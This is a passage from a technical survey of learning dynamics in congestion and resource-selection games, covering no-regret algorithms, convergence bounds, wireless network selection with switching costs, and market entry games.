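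The more recent *Convergence to Equilibrium of No-regret Dynamics in Congestion Games*, by Cevher, Dadi and colleagues, describes CongestEXP, a version of exponential weights that keeps a weight for each resource instead of each route. If a strict equilibrium exists, CongestEXP can converge to it with an error of order $m\,e^{-t^{1-\alpha}}$, where $m$ is the number of resources and $\alpha$ lies between 1/2 and 1.

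### Guarantees in polynomial time

The rule that combines exponential weights with the estimates above is called EXP3. When drivers use it to choose routes, it treats every route as a separate choice, so its regret bound grows with the square root of the number of routes. For the trip with twenty forks, the bound is about a thousand times larger than it would be if it depended only on the number of rounds.

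Cui, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback*, gave the first rule that lets independent players learn in a time that grows only polynomially with the numbers of players and resources, regardless of the number of routes. Each player keeps the same route probabilities for a block of rounds, estimates the delay on each road from the delays observed, and then shifts some probability towards the route that looks best. The player also mixes in a fixed exploration plan, chosen so that the error in the estimates depends on the number of roads, not the number of routes. The rule does not guarantee low regret to a player when the other players don't follow it.

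Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues added that guarantee in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* (2023). Each player sees the delay on every road they travel and tracks their probability of using each road. The player divides each observed delay by that road's probability, then takes a gradient step that lowers the probability of slow roads. The player then adjusts the probabilities so that they match a real mixture of routes and give every useful road at least a minimum probability. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most $m+1$ routes can produce any such set of road probabilities, so the driver with twenty forks needs at most 41 routes out of more than a million.

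*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) covers players who see only the total delay of their trip. These players explore a small set of routes from which they can work out the delays of all the others. Suppose a trip has two forks, with roads $a$ or $b$ at the first and $c$ or $d$ at the second. A driver who knows the delays of routes $ac$, $ad$ and $bc$ can calculate the delay of $bd$ as $bc + ad - ac$. With twenty such forks, 21 routes are enough. Dadi and colleagues show how to find such a set quickly in any road network without loops.

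The table gives the number of rounds needed, up to constants and logarithmic factors, to bring the average gain from deviating below $\epsilon$ with $n$ players and $m$ resources. The gain in a round is the most that any one player could reduce their delay by changing strategy alone.

| Rule | What a player sees | Rounds needed | Low regret against any rivals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues | Delay on each road used | $n^{12}m^{9}/\epsilon^6$ | No |
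| Cui and colleagues | Total delay only | $n^{12}m^{12}/\epsilon^6$ | No |
| Panageas and colleagues | Delay on each road used | $n^{6.5}m^{7}/\epsilon^5$ | Yes |
| Dadi and colleagues | Total delay only | $n^{13}m^{13}/\epsilon^5$ | Yes |

The exponents for Dadi and colleagues come from their main convergence theorem and differ slightly from those stated elsewhere in the paper. Their bound is lower than the one for Cui and colleagues' rule, which uses the same feedback, only when $\epsilon$ is smaller than $1/(nm)$.

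When each player chooses a single resource, the bound of Panageas and colleagues applies under either kind of feedback. For ten players, ten resources and $\epsilon = 0.1$, it is about three billion billion rounds, even without the constants. These bounds are useful for showing how learning time scales, but not for predicting how long learning takes. Panageas and colleagues simulated two players on a chain of road segments with hundreds of thousands of routes. The gain from deviating fell roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$, much faster than the $t^{-1/5}$ their theorem guarantees.

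Much of the difficulty comes from the players learning independently. Cui and colleagues also analyse a central coordinator, such as a navigation service that receives every driver's delays and assigns the routes. If the coordinator sees the delay on each road, it needs only about $nm^2/\epsilon^2$ rounds, or 100,000 in the same example. Its assignments are also pure, because it computes a pure approximate equilibrium from its current estimates in each round.

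Standard learning rules may be much slower. *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games*, a 2026 paper, proves that follow-the-regularized-leader rules take exponentially long in some potential games. Potential games include all congestion games, but a slow example from a routing game or a general potential game may not carry over to games in which each player picks one resource.

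### A small gain from deviating allows randomisation

Two players who choose between two equal links by flipping fair coins cannot gain by deviating. They meet the polynomial guarantees perfectly from the first round, yet they collide in half of all rounds. If the players instead choose the first link with probabilities 0.51 and 0.49, each could gain only about 0.01 by deviating, so they also count as close to equilibrium, although they will later settle on different links.

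The proofs cannot exclude this because of how they use the potential. When each player takes a gradient step on their own expected cost, together they take a gradient step on the expected potential. Panageas and colleagues show that this process reaches points where the slope of the expected potential is nearly zero, and these are approximate equilibria. The slope is zero at a local minimum, but also at a saddle such as the mixed equilibrium. Noise may well push players off a saddle, but the time bounds do not rely on that effect.

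Even when the average gain is small, some rounds can be far from equilibrium. Panageas and colleagues show that if the average gain is below $\epsilon$, then for any $\delta$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no player could gain more than $\epsilon/\delta^2$ by switching in a share $1-\delta$ of the rounds. To be 90% sure that 90% of the rounds are within 0.1 of equilibrium, the average gain has to be below 0.001. The bound on the number of rounds grows with $1/\epsilon^5$, so it is ten billion times larger for an average gain of 0.001 than for one of 0.1. Michou and colleagues have since proved a convergence rate for the last round, but for players who deliberately steer towards one shared mixed equilibrium.

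### Why exact pure equilibria are hard to find for routes

Finding a pure equilibrium of a general congestion game is PLS-complete, so no learning rule is likely to find one quickly. If drivers could always reach a pure equilibrium after polynomially many rounds of quick calculations, a single computer could find one in polynomial time by simulating all the drivers.

The difficulty is in reaching an exact equilibrium. If drivers move one at a time, and only when they save at least $\epsilon$, each move lowers the potential by at least $\epsilon$. The potential is at most $nm$ times the highest cost of any road, so the number of moves is at most that amount divided by $\epsilon$. The result is a pure assignment in which no driver could save $\epsilon$ or more by moving. This takes few moves when $\epsilon$ is a reasonable fraction of the highest cost. But road costs can have many digits, and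 the costs of two routes can differ only in the last one. Reaching an exact equilibrium may then require an $\epsilon$ so small that the limit on the number of moves becomes exponential.

Michou and colleagues recall that finding an approximate equilibrium is still hard when the gain is measured as a percentage of each driver's own delay. Yakov Babichenko and Aviad Rubinstein showed in 2021 that finding a mixed equilibrium to exponential precision is as hard as any problem that is in both PLS and PPAD (PPAD includes finding equilibria of general games). Researchers expect no fast method for the hardest problems in both classes either, but they think these are easier than the hardest problems in PLS.

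However, a pure equilibrium can be found quickly when all drivers travel between the same two points. With $n$ drivers, each road can be split into $n$ lanes that hold one driver each, where the delay in lane $j$ is the delay each driver would have on the road if $j$ drivers used it. The routing with the smallest total lane delay fills each road's fastest lanes first, so its total lane delay equals the potential. Standard methods for network flows find this routing quickly, and it is a pure equilibrium because no single move can lower the potential further. These methods require knowing the delays on every road, so drivers who see only their own delays cannot use them.

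When each player picks a single resource, players who take turns making improving moves reach a pure equilibrium quickly. Samuel Ieong and colleagues showed in 2005 that this takes at most $n^2m$ steps, whatever the order of the moves. There are only $nm$ possible costs, one for each resource and each load. Replacing each cost by its rank, from 1 for the lowest to at most $nm$ for the highest, leaves the improving moves unchanged, because a player gains by moving exactly when the new cost has a lower rank. The potential built from these ranks is a sum of $n$ terms of at most $nm$ each, so it never exceeds $n^2m$, and each improving move lowers it by at least 1.

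For ten tasks on ten machines, this gives at most 1,000 moves, regardless of the size or precision of the costs. The argument fails for routes because drivers compare sums of costs, and replacing costs with their ranks can change how the sums compare. Suppose one route has roads that cost 1 and 5, and another has roads that cost 3 and 4. The first route has the lower total, 6 against 7. Replacing the four costs with their ranks gives $1+4$ and $2+3$, which are equal.

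When each player chooses a single resource, players who know the costs and take turns can therefore reach a pure equilibrium quickly. Players who see only their own delays still have to discover which moves would help them while others are moving too.

### Rules that reinforce successful choices

Players can also learn from their own costs without dividing by probabilities. *Learning Equilibria in Games by Stochastic Distributed Algorithms* (Bournez and Cohen, 2018) studies rules in which all players choose a resource in each round, but only one player, picked at random, updates their probabilities. That player shifts probability towards the resource they just used, and shifts more if its cost was low. A likely choice receives these increases more often, but each increase is smaller because less probability is left to shift. On average, the probabilities therefore follow a form of the replicator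 dynamics.

Bournez and Cohen prove that the potential falls on average in potential games. For generic potential games, they bound the expected time to approach a Nash equilibrium by the initial potential divided by the desired accuracy, with a step size proportional to that accuracy.

Under simple reinforcement, players can get stuck on a bad choice. Suppose two players each choose link A with probability 0.99 and link B otherwise, and each receives a payoff of 1 when alone on a link and 0.5 when sharing it. After every round, each player lowers the probability of the unused link by a fraction equal to a tenth of the payoff and adds the difference to the link just used. Each collision on A then multiplies the probability of B by 0.95. The chance that neither player ever tries B again is about two in three. In that case they collide forever, although either could do better by switching.

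Peyton Young's trial-and-error learning, published in 2009, avoids this by having players remember a usual choice and its payoff as a benchmark. A content player occasionally experiments, keeps the new choice if its payoff is higher than the benchmark, and otherwise goes back. If the payoff changes while the player is not experimenting, the player waits to see whether the change lasts. A lasting improvement raises the benchmark, while a lasting loss makes the player discontent. Discontent players try choices at random until they accept one, and they are more likely to accept a choice with a higher payoff.

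Suppose two content players share link A. One experiments with B, sees its cost fall from 2 to 1, and stays there. The other sees its own cost on A fall, waits one round, and adopts the lower cost as its new benchmark. From then on, if either player experiments, the two collide, and the experimenter goes back before the other reacts. If each player experiments in 1% of rounds, they collide in about 2%. Young proved that in generic games with at least one pure equilibrium, players spend nearly all their time at such an equilibrium if experiments are rare enough.

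Random variation in delays causes trouble for this rule. If a driver's usual 20-minute trip takes 22 minutes one morning by chance, the rule cannot distinguish this from a change in other drivers' behaviour. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements*, notes that earlier benchmark rules dealt with noise by having players coordinate when they experiment.

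Chasparis instead combines reinforcement with a benchmark called the aspiration level, a slowly updated average of the player's past payoffs. Each player draws a choice from a set of probabilities, which smooths out the noise, and with a small probability $\lambda$ picks at random. If the latest payoff is at or above the aspiration level, the player shifts probability towards the choice in proportion to the payoff. If the payoff falls short, the shift is reduced in proportion to the shortfall.

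Suppose again that a player gets 1 when alone on a link and 0.5 when sharing, and that the rule subtracts half of any shortfall. Players used to sharing A have an aspiration level of 0.5. If one of them tries B by chance, the payoff of 1 is above that level, so the player reinforces B with full strength 1. Players used to separate links have an aspiration level of 1. If one of them tries the other's link, the payoff of 0.5 falls short by 0.5, so the reinforcement is only 0.25. The rule therefore reinforces a random move out of a collision four times as strongly as a random move into one, compared with twice as strongly without the aspiration level.

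Chasparis proves that when the steps, the random moves and the noise are all small enough, players who don't coordinate their experiments still spend almost all their time close to pure equilibria. The result holds in every weakly acyclic game with positive payoffs. A game is weakly acyclic if, from any assignment, some sequence of improving moves by single players leads to a pure equilibrium. All congestion games are weakly acyclic, and they remain so when each player's payoff is one divided by their total delay, because the same moves are still improvements. Chasparis also simulates the rule in load-balancing games.

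This guarantee describes long-run behavior and does not bound how many rounds the players need to reach it. If players pick at random less often, they make fewer mistakes once settled but take longer to leave a bad assignment.

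## Mobile devices choosing wireless networks: the cost of switching

A phone loses its connection for several seconds when it changes network, so continuing to randomise reduces how much it can download, even when the devices are well spread across the networks. EXP3, the standard rule for players who see only their own results, changes network so often that in one set of simulations devices downloaded more by picking a network at random and never leaving it. Rules that keep each choice for longer recover most of the loss. A switching cost also slows learning, because a device that stays on one network cannot observe whether another has improved.

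### Sharing bandwidth

Appavoo, Gilbert and Tan (2017), in *Shrewd Selection Speeds Surfing*, model the choice between WiFi and cellular networks as a repeated resource-selection game. They divide time into slots, 15 seconds long in their tests. In each slot every device picks one network and sees only its own bit rate. In their simulations, a network with bandwidth $B_k$ and $n_k$ devices gives each device a rate of $B_k/n_k$. The time needed to download a megabit is then $n_k/B_k$, so the networks behave like machines of different speeds. A device that changes network receives nothing while it reconnects:

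$$\text{data received in a slot} = \frac{B_k}{n_k} \times (\text{slot length} - \text{reconnection delay}).$$

The delay is zero for a device that stays where it is.

The main simulations have 20 devices and three networks with a total bandwidth of 33 Mbps. If the networks offer 4, 7 and 22 Mbps, the equilibrium loads are 2, 4 and 14 devices. The 14 devices on the largest network each get 1.57 Mbps. A device that switched alone would get 1.33 Mbps on the smallest network or 1.4 Mbps on the middle one. If each network offers 11 Mbps, the equilibrium has seven devices on each of two networks and six on the third.

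Randomising wastes little bandwidth in this game because a network is fully used whenever it has at least one device. Uneven loads give devices unequal shares but don't lower the total. When 20 devices pick uniformly among three networks in each slot, each network is empty in only about 0.03% of slots. But each device changes network in two thirds of slots and has to reconnect every time.

### Why EXP3 does badly

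In theory, devices that use EXP3 with very small steps approach a pure equilibrium if the networks' bit rates are drawn at random. But Appavoo and colleagues found that EXP3 often did worse than simple greedy rules, because it ignores the cost of switching and learns slowly.

EXP3 randomly picks a network again in every slot, so a device switches often even after it has learned a clear preference. A device that chooses one network with probability 0.75 and the other two with probability 0.125 each changes network in 41% of slots. A device that has learned all it can but still explores in 10% of slots changes network in about 13% of slots.

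EXP3 is slow because the networks offer similar bit rates near equilibrium. EXP3 needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so suppose a device divides its bit rates by 22 Mbps. On the unequal networks, a device on the largest gets 1.57 Mbps and would get 1.4 Mbps on the next largest, a scaled difference of about 0.008. In EXP3 the exploration rate $\gamma$ also sets the step size, which is $\gamma/3$ for three networks. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the log-odds between the two networks move by about 0.00026 per slot on average. Going from equal odds to three to one takes about 4,200 slots, or more than 17 hours. In some of Appavoo and colleagues' simulations, EXP3 took more than 80,000 slots to settle, the equivalent of over 14 days.

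Appavoo and colleagues' rule, Smart EXP3, learns from the bit rate alone and uses other ways to reduce how often devices switch networks. They decided against subtracting the reconnection delay from the payoff because this would count against fast networks that take a long time to join.

### How Smart EXP3 works

A device using Smart EXP3 keeps each choice for a block of slots and updates its probabilities only when the block ends. If it has already chosen a network $x$ times, its next block there lasts $(1+b)^x$ slots, rounded up. The tests use $b = 0.1$, so a block lasts 3 slots after ten earlier choices of that network, 7 after twenty and 46 after forty. Blocks end at different times on different devices, so fewer devices switch networks at once.

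The device first tries every network once, in random order. For some time after that, it flips a coin before each block. On heads it takes the network with the highest average bit rate so far, and on tails it picks a network at random using EXP3's probabilities. The coin flips keep about half the devices exploring, because they would crowd together if every device always took the network that looked best.

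The device also checks each new network after one slot. If the bit rate is lower than in the previous block, it returns to its previous network. At an equilibrium, a device that moves alone never gains, so this rule usually limits the loss from a bad move to one slot and two reconnections. It also gives the other devices little time to react. A device cannot go back twice in a row, which stops it from switching back and forth between two networks.

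Finally, the device sometimes resets by making its blocks short again and trying every network, while keeping its learned weights. It resets when it chooses its favourite network with a probability of at least 0.75 and that network's block length is at least 40 slots, or when the bit rate on its most used network has dropped by at least 15% for more than four slots. Without resets, a device could stay in a long block while better networks became free.

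### Simulations and field tests

Appavoo and colleagues simulated each rule 500 times, with each run lasting five hours (1,200 slots). They count a run as settled once every device has a network that it chooses with probability at least 0.75 from then until the end of the run. The table lists the typical download per device and the median time to settle among the runs that did.

| Rule | Download, unequal networks (GB) | Download, equal networks (GB) | Slots to settle, unequal / equal |
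|---|---|---|---|
| EXP3 | 2.89 | 2.73 | never |
| Random network, never changed | 2.56 | 3.43 | not applicable |
| Greedy (try each network, then take the best average) | 3.12 | 3.62 | not applicable |
| EXP3 with blocks | 3.54 | 3.65 | 1,026 / 810 |
| EXP3 with blocks and greedy choices | 3.41 | 3.58 | 584 / 366 |
| Smart EXP3 without resets | 3.53 | 3.55 | 359 / 245 |
| Smart EXP3 | 3.53 | 3.62 | not applicable |
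| Central assignment to an equilibrium | 3.54 | 3.54 | not applicable |

An equal share of all the bandwidth would be 3.71 GB, and EXP3 falls 26% short of this on equal networks. The networks are almost never empty, so nearly all of the shortfall must be reconnection time. Devices probably switch networks in at most two thirds of slots, so each switch would take an average of six seconds or more.

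Blocks alone account for almost all of the gain in download, and the other features mainly help the devices settle. With only blocks, a little over 40% of runs settled, and rarely at an equilibrium. When devices also used greedy choices and switching back, 99.4% of runs on unequal networks and all runs on equal ones settled at an equilibrium, typically after 60 to 90 minutes.

Some rules beat the central assignment on equal networks because the table reports median downloads. The central assignment keeps 14 of the 20 devices on crowded networks for the whole five hours, so the median device downloads 3.54 GB, although the average is 3.71 GB. Under Smart EXP3, devices can change places after a reset. Its spread of downloads between devices was 80% smaller than the greedy rule's on unequal networks and 55% smaller on equal ones.

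The greedy rule also does poorly when the networks have unequal speeds. While the devices try each network in random order, about a third of them are on the 4 Mbps network at any time, so each gets much less bandwidth there than it would if only two devices used it. Most devices then never return to that network, and on average 8 GB of the available 74 GB went unused. When 16 of the 20 devices left halfway through a run, only devices running Smart EXP3 with resets found the bandwidth this freed.

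In a laboratory test, 14 small computers shared three WiFi access points of 4, 7 and 22 Mbps in ten two-hour runs. Each device typically downloaded 6.89% of the total available with Smart EXP3, against 6.29% with the greedy rule, and the spread between devices was about half as large. Devices switched networks a median of 73.5 times with Smart EXP3, against 3 with the greedy rule. Smart EXP3 devices switched once every 98 seconds, compared with once every five minutes in the simulations, because noisy bit rates triggered more resets.

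In the coffee shop field test, one laptop downloaded a 500 MB file over either the public WiFi or a cellular connection. Over 12 runs of each rule, downloads took an average of 12.90 minutes with Smart EXP3 and 15.67 with the greedy rule, a reduction of about 18%. Part of that gap could be chance, because the runs took place one after another while the load on both networks varied. This comparison leaves out EXP3. The test measures how well Smart EXP3 copes with changing networks, but with only one laptop it can't show whether many devices using the rule would settle.

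Replays of recorded bit rates gave similar results. Smart EXP3 downloaded 7% to 54% more than the greedy rule on three of four pairs of recordings. On the fourth, where the cellular network was always better, it downloaded 4% less.

### Few switches, but no guarantee of low regret

Without resets, the number of changes over $T$ slots with $k$ networks is less than

$$\frac{3k\,\log(T+1)}{\log(1+b)}.$$

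The logarithm appears because the blocks grow geometrically. After $f$ blocks on one network, a device has spent about $((1+b)^f - 1)/b$ slots there, so $f$ cannot exceed $\log(T+1)/\log(1+b)$. Multiplying by $k$ covers all the networks, and the factor of 3 allows for the first round of exploration and for moves that the device reverses. With three networks, $b = 0.1$ and a million slots (about half a year), the bound is roughly 1,300 changes. A device that picked uniformly at random in every slot would switch about 667,000 times.

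Resets remove this advantage over long periods. A network's blocks reach 40 slots after about 400 slots, so a settled device resets every couple of hours, and the number of times it changes network then grows in proportion to time. At the simulated rate of 61 changes in 1,200 slots, there would be about 51,000 changes in a million slots, still a thirteenth of the number under uniform choice.

Appavoo and colleagues also write that Smart EXP3 keeps a "logarithmic" regret and performs nearly as well in the long run as the best fixed network, but their bound does not support this. Without resets, the bound is the sum of three terms. One, for reconnections, is the switching bound above multiplied by the average delay and the average bit rate, so it is logarithmic in $T$. Another depends only on the number of networks and the exploration rate. The largest is at least $G_{\max}(T)$, the total gain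 from always using the best network, so even a device that downloaded nothing would satisfy the bound. This term grows in proportion to $T$ if the best network has a steady bit rate. In the standard bound for EXP3, the corresponding term is only a small multiple of $G_{\max}(T)$, and a suitable $\gamma$ makes the whole bound grow like $\sqrt{T}$.

No proof could establish the claim for arbitrary sequences of bit rates. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, study players who see only their own losses and may switch at most $S$ times. The lowest regret such a player can guarantee with $n$ choices is $T\sqrt{n/S}$, up to logarithmic factors. If $S$ grows only like $\log T$, the worst-case regret is almost proportional to $T$.

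### Why switching costs slow learning

Suppose each switch adds a loss equal to the largest possible loss in one round. With bandit feedback and a fixed number of choices, a player can keep regret over $T$ rounds to about $\sqrt{T}$ without switching costs, but the best possible rate with them is about $T^{2/3}$. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this raises the regret from 1,000 to 10,000.

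A player can achieve the higher rate by keeping each choice for a block of $B$ rounds. The player then switches at most $T/B$ times, but also learns only $T/B$ times, from block totals that can be as large as $B$, so the ordinary regret is about $\sqrt{TB}$. With a million rounds and blocks of 100, the number of switches and the ordinary regret are both about 10,000. Shorter blocks allow more switches, and longer ones increase the ordinary regret because the player learns more slowly.

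Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that no rule can do much better in the worst case. In their construction, the losses of all choices rise and fall together at random, as the speeds of several networks might over an evening. One choice is always better than the rest by about $T^{-1/3}$, or 0.01 for a million rounds. A player who stays on one choice cannot tell whether it is the best one. The player can get evidence only by switching and comparing the losses just before and just after.

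Each comparison is noisy, so detecting a gap of 0.01 takes about $1/0.01^2 = 10{,}000$ switches. A player who switches less often cannot identify the best choice and loses about 0.01 per round over a large share of the million rounds, for a total loss that is also about 10,000.

Dekel and colleagues generate the shared fluctuation with a random walk in which round $t$ builds on an earlier round, found by changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0. Round 180 (10110100), for example, builds on round 176 (10110000). This walk stays within the permitted range of losses, and a player learns little from each switch. An ordinary random walk would wander outside that range. If the fluctuation were instead independent from round to round, a player could average it out by staying on each choice for a long time, and would need hardly any switches.

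Their result also explains why EXP3 switches so often. If a rule has regret of order $T^{a}$, not counting switching costs, some loss sequences force it to switch about $T^{2(1-a)}$ times. EXP3 has $a = 1/2$, so in the worst case its number of switches is nearly proportional to the number of rounds.

With full feedback there is no such penalty, because a player can compare the choices without switching. *Online Switching Control as Learning with Experts* (2026) explains that the best regret stays at order $\sqrt{T}$ if the player samples lazily. In one version, from 2010, the player keeps its current choice with a probability equal to the factor by which that choice's weight has just shrunk, and otherwise draws again. With a step size of 0.01 and losses of at most 1, the chance of a redraw in any round is at most 1%, yet each choice is as likely in each round as under ordinary multiplicative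 weights. A player can therefore use a mixed strategy without changing its choice often. The full-information rule in Appavoo and colleagues' simulations redrew in every slot, and its downloads of 2.92 and 2.71 GB were hardly different from EXP3's.

Two recent papers refine the theory for partial feedback. Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, proves that the exact worst-case rate for $K$ choices is $K^{1/3}T^{2/3}$ divided by $\log^{2/3}(2+T/K)$, up to constant factors, so simple blocks are not quite optimal. Gan's rule switches up to four times per block, at random moments. It compares average losses before and after a switch over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more rounds, which gives the most weight to rounds close to the switch. For three networks and a million slots, the logarithmic factor is about 5, though constants could outweigh it. *The Price of Partial Information with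 Switching Costs* (2026) covers players who also see the losses of some choices they did not make, as a phone might if it could measure a second network while connected to the first. According to Gan, that paper establishes which patterns of this extra information allow regret of order $\sqrt{T}$.

How far these worst cases apply to phones depends on what the other devices do. Once the others have settled on their networks, each network's bit rate roughly follows a fixed distribution, so a device can compare averages measured at different times. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that when the distributions are fixed, the best long-run regret is the same with or without a switching cost.

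If rivals react to the device's choices, its worst-case regret is much higher. Altschuler and Talwar note that adaptive opponents can force regret proportional to $T$ on any player with switching costs. Suppose an opponent always blocks the network that the device used in the previous slot and leaves the others perfect. If switching loses a full slot's download, the device loses that much in every slot, whether it stays or moves. Yet at least one of the $n$ networks is blocked in at most $1/n$ of the slots, so the device's regret grows in proportion to $T$. Ordinary devices are less hostile because they seek good connections for themselves, so the regret for phones lies somewhere between the two cases.

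### Putting the switching penalty into the game

Smart EXP3 players ignore the switching cost when they compare networks. *Congestion-Aware Distributed Network Selection for Integrated Cellular and Wi-Fi Networks* (Cheung, Hou and colleagues, 2017) includes the cost in what players optimise. Each switch takes a number of time slots and adds a penalty for battery use and disruption. Each player plans which network to use in every slot, based on where they are likely to be and which networks are available there.

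Such a plan is like a route, with each network in each time slot acting as a road that gets slower as more users take it. A user's switching cost depends only on that user's own plan, so adding everyone's switching costs to the potential leaves it a potential. Cheung and colleagues prove that the game has a potential, and therefore a pure equilibrium, even when users know only the probabilities of one another's movements. Users can reach an equilibrium by taking turns improving their plans, using congestion statistics from the network operator.

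A switching cost makes small imbalances worth tolerating. Suppose eight devices are on one 11 Mbps network and six on another. A device that moves from the first to the second raises its rate from 1.375 to 1.57 Mbps. If it loses six seconds of download, it comes out ahead only after about 48 seconds. A user who is about to walk out of range is better off staying on the crowded network.

In simulations with a medium switching cost, Cheung and colleagues' method raised users' average utility by 66.7% compared with two simple policies: always using the cellular network, and joining WiFi whenever it is available. Many smartphones use the second policy by default. It sends nearby devices to the same WiFi network and can cause a "ping-pong effect", in which devices keep switching back and forth. This policy did reasonably well when the switching cost was low and WiFi was scarce.

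Devices can also switch back and forth between networks without any randomness. *RAT Selection Games in HetNets*, by Aryafar, Keshavarz-Haddad and colleagues, studies devices that move one at a time, and only to improve their own speed. It distinguishes two ways of sharing a connection. On WiFi, all devices get the same speed, so a slow device slows down the rest. Two devices that could reach 54 and 6 Mbps alone would each get 5.4 Mbps together. On many cellular networks, each device gets an equal share of time, so the same two devices would get 27 and 3 Mbps.

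If all networks share in the same way, devices must eventually stop switching. On WiFi networks, suppose we list all devices' speeds from lowest to highest. When a device switches, the devices it leaves speed up, and those it joins are still faster than it was before. The first entry in the list that changes therefore increases, and this cannot go on forever.

On cellular networks, a series of moves cannot return to its starting point. Each move gives an inequality between the mover's new speed and its old one. If the series did return, multiplying these inequalities would put every device's transmission rate and every sharing factor on both sides, leaving the contradiction $1 > 1$.

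Neither argument works when the two types of network mix. A device that joins a cellular network can push a slower device there below the newcomer's own previous speed. On WiFi, the effect of a newcomer depends on which device it is, so the factors no longer cancel. Aryafar and colleagues give an example in which two devices can keep making improving moves forever.

Aryafar and colleagues use hysteresis, which makes a device's willingness to switch depend on its past switches. A device moves only if its expected speed on the new network has exceeded its current speed by a set factor for several slots. If the new network is of the other type, the expected speed must also exceed a threshold, which the device updates with every such move. They prove that suitable thresholds restore convergence. To avoid simultaneous moves, a device switches only with some probability, which it lowers each time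 it finds that others moved to the same network at the same time. In simulations based on hundreds of indoor measurements, devices settled after few switches.

*Smooth Handovers via Smoothed Online Learning* (2025) treats switching between cells as a smoothed online learning problem, in which the learner is penalized for changing its decision. *Deep reinforcement learning-based optimization of multi-RAT handovers* (2026) trains a neural network to choose between 5G and WiFi for moving devices, and evaluates both how often the devices switch and how much traffic moves to WiFi.

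### Splitting traffic between networks

A device that can hold two connections at once can split its packets between the networks, so that its probabilities become shares of traffic. Suppose two devices each send half their packets over link A and half over link B, the two equal links. Each link then carries as much traffic as one device produces, and the cost is 1, as in the pure equilibrium, instead of 1.5 when each device flips a coin for all its traffic. The randomness also averages out if a device chooses a link at random for each packet. Over 1,000 packets, the share on A is typically within 1.6 percentage points of one half.

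Coucheney, Touati and Gaujal (2008) use this idea in *A Distributed Algorithm for Fair and Efficient User-Network Association*, but only while devices learn. Each device starts with equal shares for all its networks and picks one at random for each packet. The base station reports a payoff, and the device shifts traffic towards the network it just used, much as players do under Bournez and Cohen's reinforcement rules.

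The payoff is the device's own speed minus the total speed it takes from the other devices at the same station. When one device switches stations, its payoff changes by the same amount as the total speed of all devices, so that total is the potential. With this payoff, every assignment where the devices settle is at least a local optimum.

Coucheney and colleagues prove that, for small steps, each device ends up on a single network. This holds even when a device is indifferent between two networks, whereas a third EXP3 player on two equal links can keep randomising forever. The indifferent device's split between the two networks drifts at random. Because the step size stays constant, every packet changes the split unless the device already uses only one network, so the split can settle only at that point. If the step size shrank over time, a device could be left with a permanent split.

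They want to avoid a permanent split between networks because different technologies have different delays, packet sizes and coding, which makes a message hard to reassemble. They describe mixed equilibria as "perpetual handover between networks". The objection to splitting is weaker for two WiFi networks, and they contrast their setting with earlier work on that case. A device that splits its messages must also find the right share for each network. Appavoo and colleagues point out that choosing the best network matters even for software that uses several connections at once.

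In simulations with one large WiMAX cell and several WiFi hotspots, the fastest version of Coucheney and colleagues' algorithm needed fewer than 80 updates on average. Devices with a choice of two networks switched fewer than 20 times before settling, and those with a choice of three switched fewer than 25 times. When devices came and went, total speed averaged 40.1 Mbps with the algorithm, compared with 29.9 Mbps when each new device joined whichever network was fastest at the time and stayed there.

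Maximising total speed can be unfair. In an example with 20 devices, the most efficient assignment reached 31.3 Mbps, but one device got 9.6 Mbps while nine got 0.8 Mbps each. A payoff that gives more weight to slow devices lowered the total to 28.3 Mbps and gave every device at least 1.1 Mbps.

Learning is not worthwhile for very short connections, which end before the shares settle. In a test where 90% of connections lasted less than a second, Coucheney and colleagues sent the short connections straight to WiFi and let only the long ones learn. The average total speed was 39.2 Mbps, compared with 39.1 Mbps when every connection learned, and devices switched less often.

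## People and simulated learners deciding whether to enter a crowded market or bar

When people repeatedly decide whether to enter a crowded market, roughly the right number soon enter, but it takes much longer to settle who enters. Standard learning models predict that a group eventually sorts itself into players who always enter and players who always stay out. In one laboratory experiment, two of three groups of six sorted themselves completely within 100 rounds when everyone could see everyone else's choices, while groups with less information sorted themselves only partly. In another experiment, 18 people chose between two roads 200 times, and on average about a quarter of them changed road each round.

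### The market entry game

In a market entry game, each of $N$ players either stays out and receives a fixed payoff $v$, or enters and receives

$$v + r(c - m),$$

where $m$ is the number of entrants, $c$ is the market's capacity, and the positive constant $r$ sets how quickly crowding lowers the payoff. Staying out works like a resource whose cost never changes, so this is a resource-selection game with two resources, written in payoffs instead of costs. Entering pays more than staying out only if there are fewer than $c$ entrants.

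Duffy and Hopkins (2004) list the equilibria in *Learning, Information and Sorting in Market Entry Games*. If $c$ is not a whole number, every pure equilibrium is strict, and the number of entrants is the largest whole number below $c$. If $c$ is a whole number, $c-1$ players can enter and $N-c$ stay out, while the last player, like the third player on two equal links, earns the same either way (here $v$) and can enter with any probability.

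There is also a symmetric mixed equilibrium. If everyone enters with probability $p$, an entrant expects $(N-1)p$ others, so $1+(N-1)p$ entrants in all. Entering and staying out pay the same on average when this equals $c$, which gives

$$p = \frac{c-1}{N-1}.$$

Duffy and Hopkins's experiment used six players, a capacity of 2.1, $v = \$8$ and $r = \$2$. A sole entrant earns \$10.20, while two entrants earn \$8.20 each, three earn \$6.20 and six earn \$0.20. The game has 15 pure equilibria, one for each possible pair of entrants. In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each player enters with probability $1.1/5 = 0.22$.

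| Outcome | Average number of entrants | Group's total payoff per round |
|---|---|---|
| One entrant each round | 1 | \$50.20 |
| Two steady entrants (pure equilibrium) | 2 | \$48.40 |
| Two players always out, four entering with probability 0.37 (mixed equilibrium) | 1.47 | \$48.00 |
| Everyone entering with probability 0.22 (symmetric mixed equilibrium) | 1.32 | \$48.00 |

The group earns the most when only one player enters, but this is not an equilibrium because a second player would gain 20 cents by entering. When players randomise, the group earns only 40 cents a round less than with two steady entrants, but the number of entrants becomes unpredictable. Nobody enters in 23% of rounds, and three or more enter in about one round in eight.

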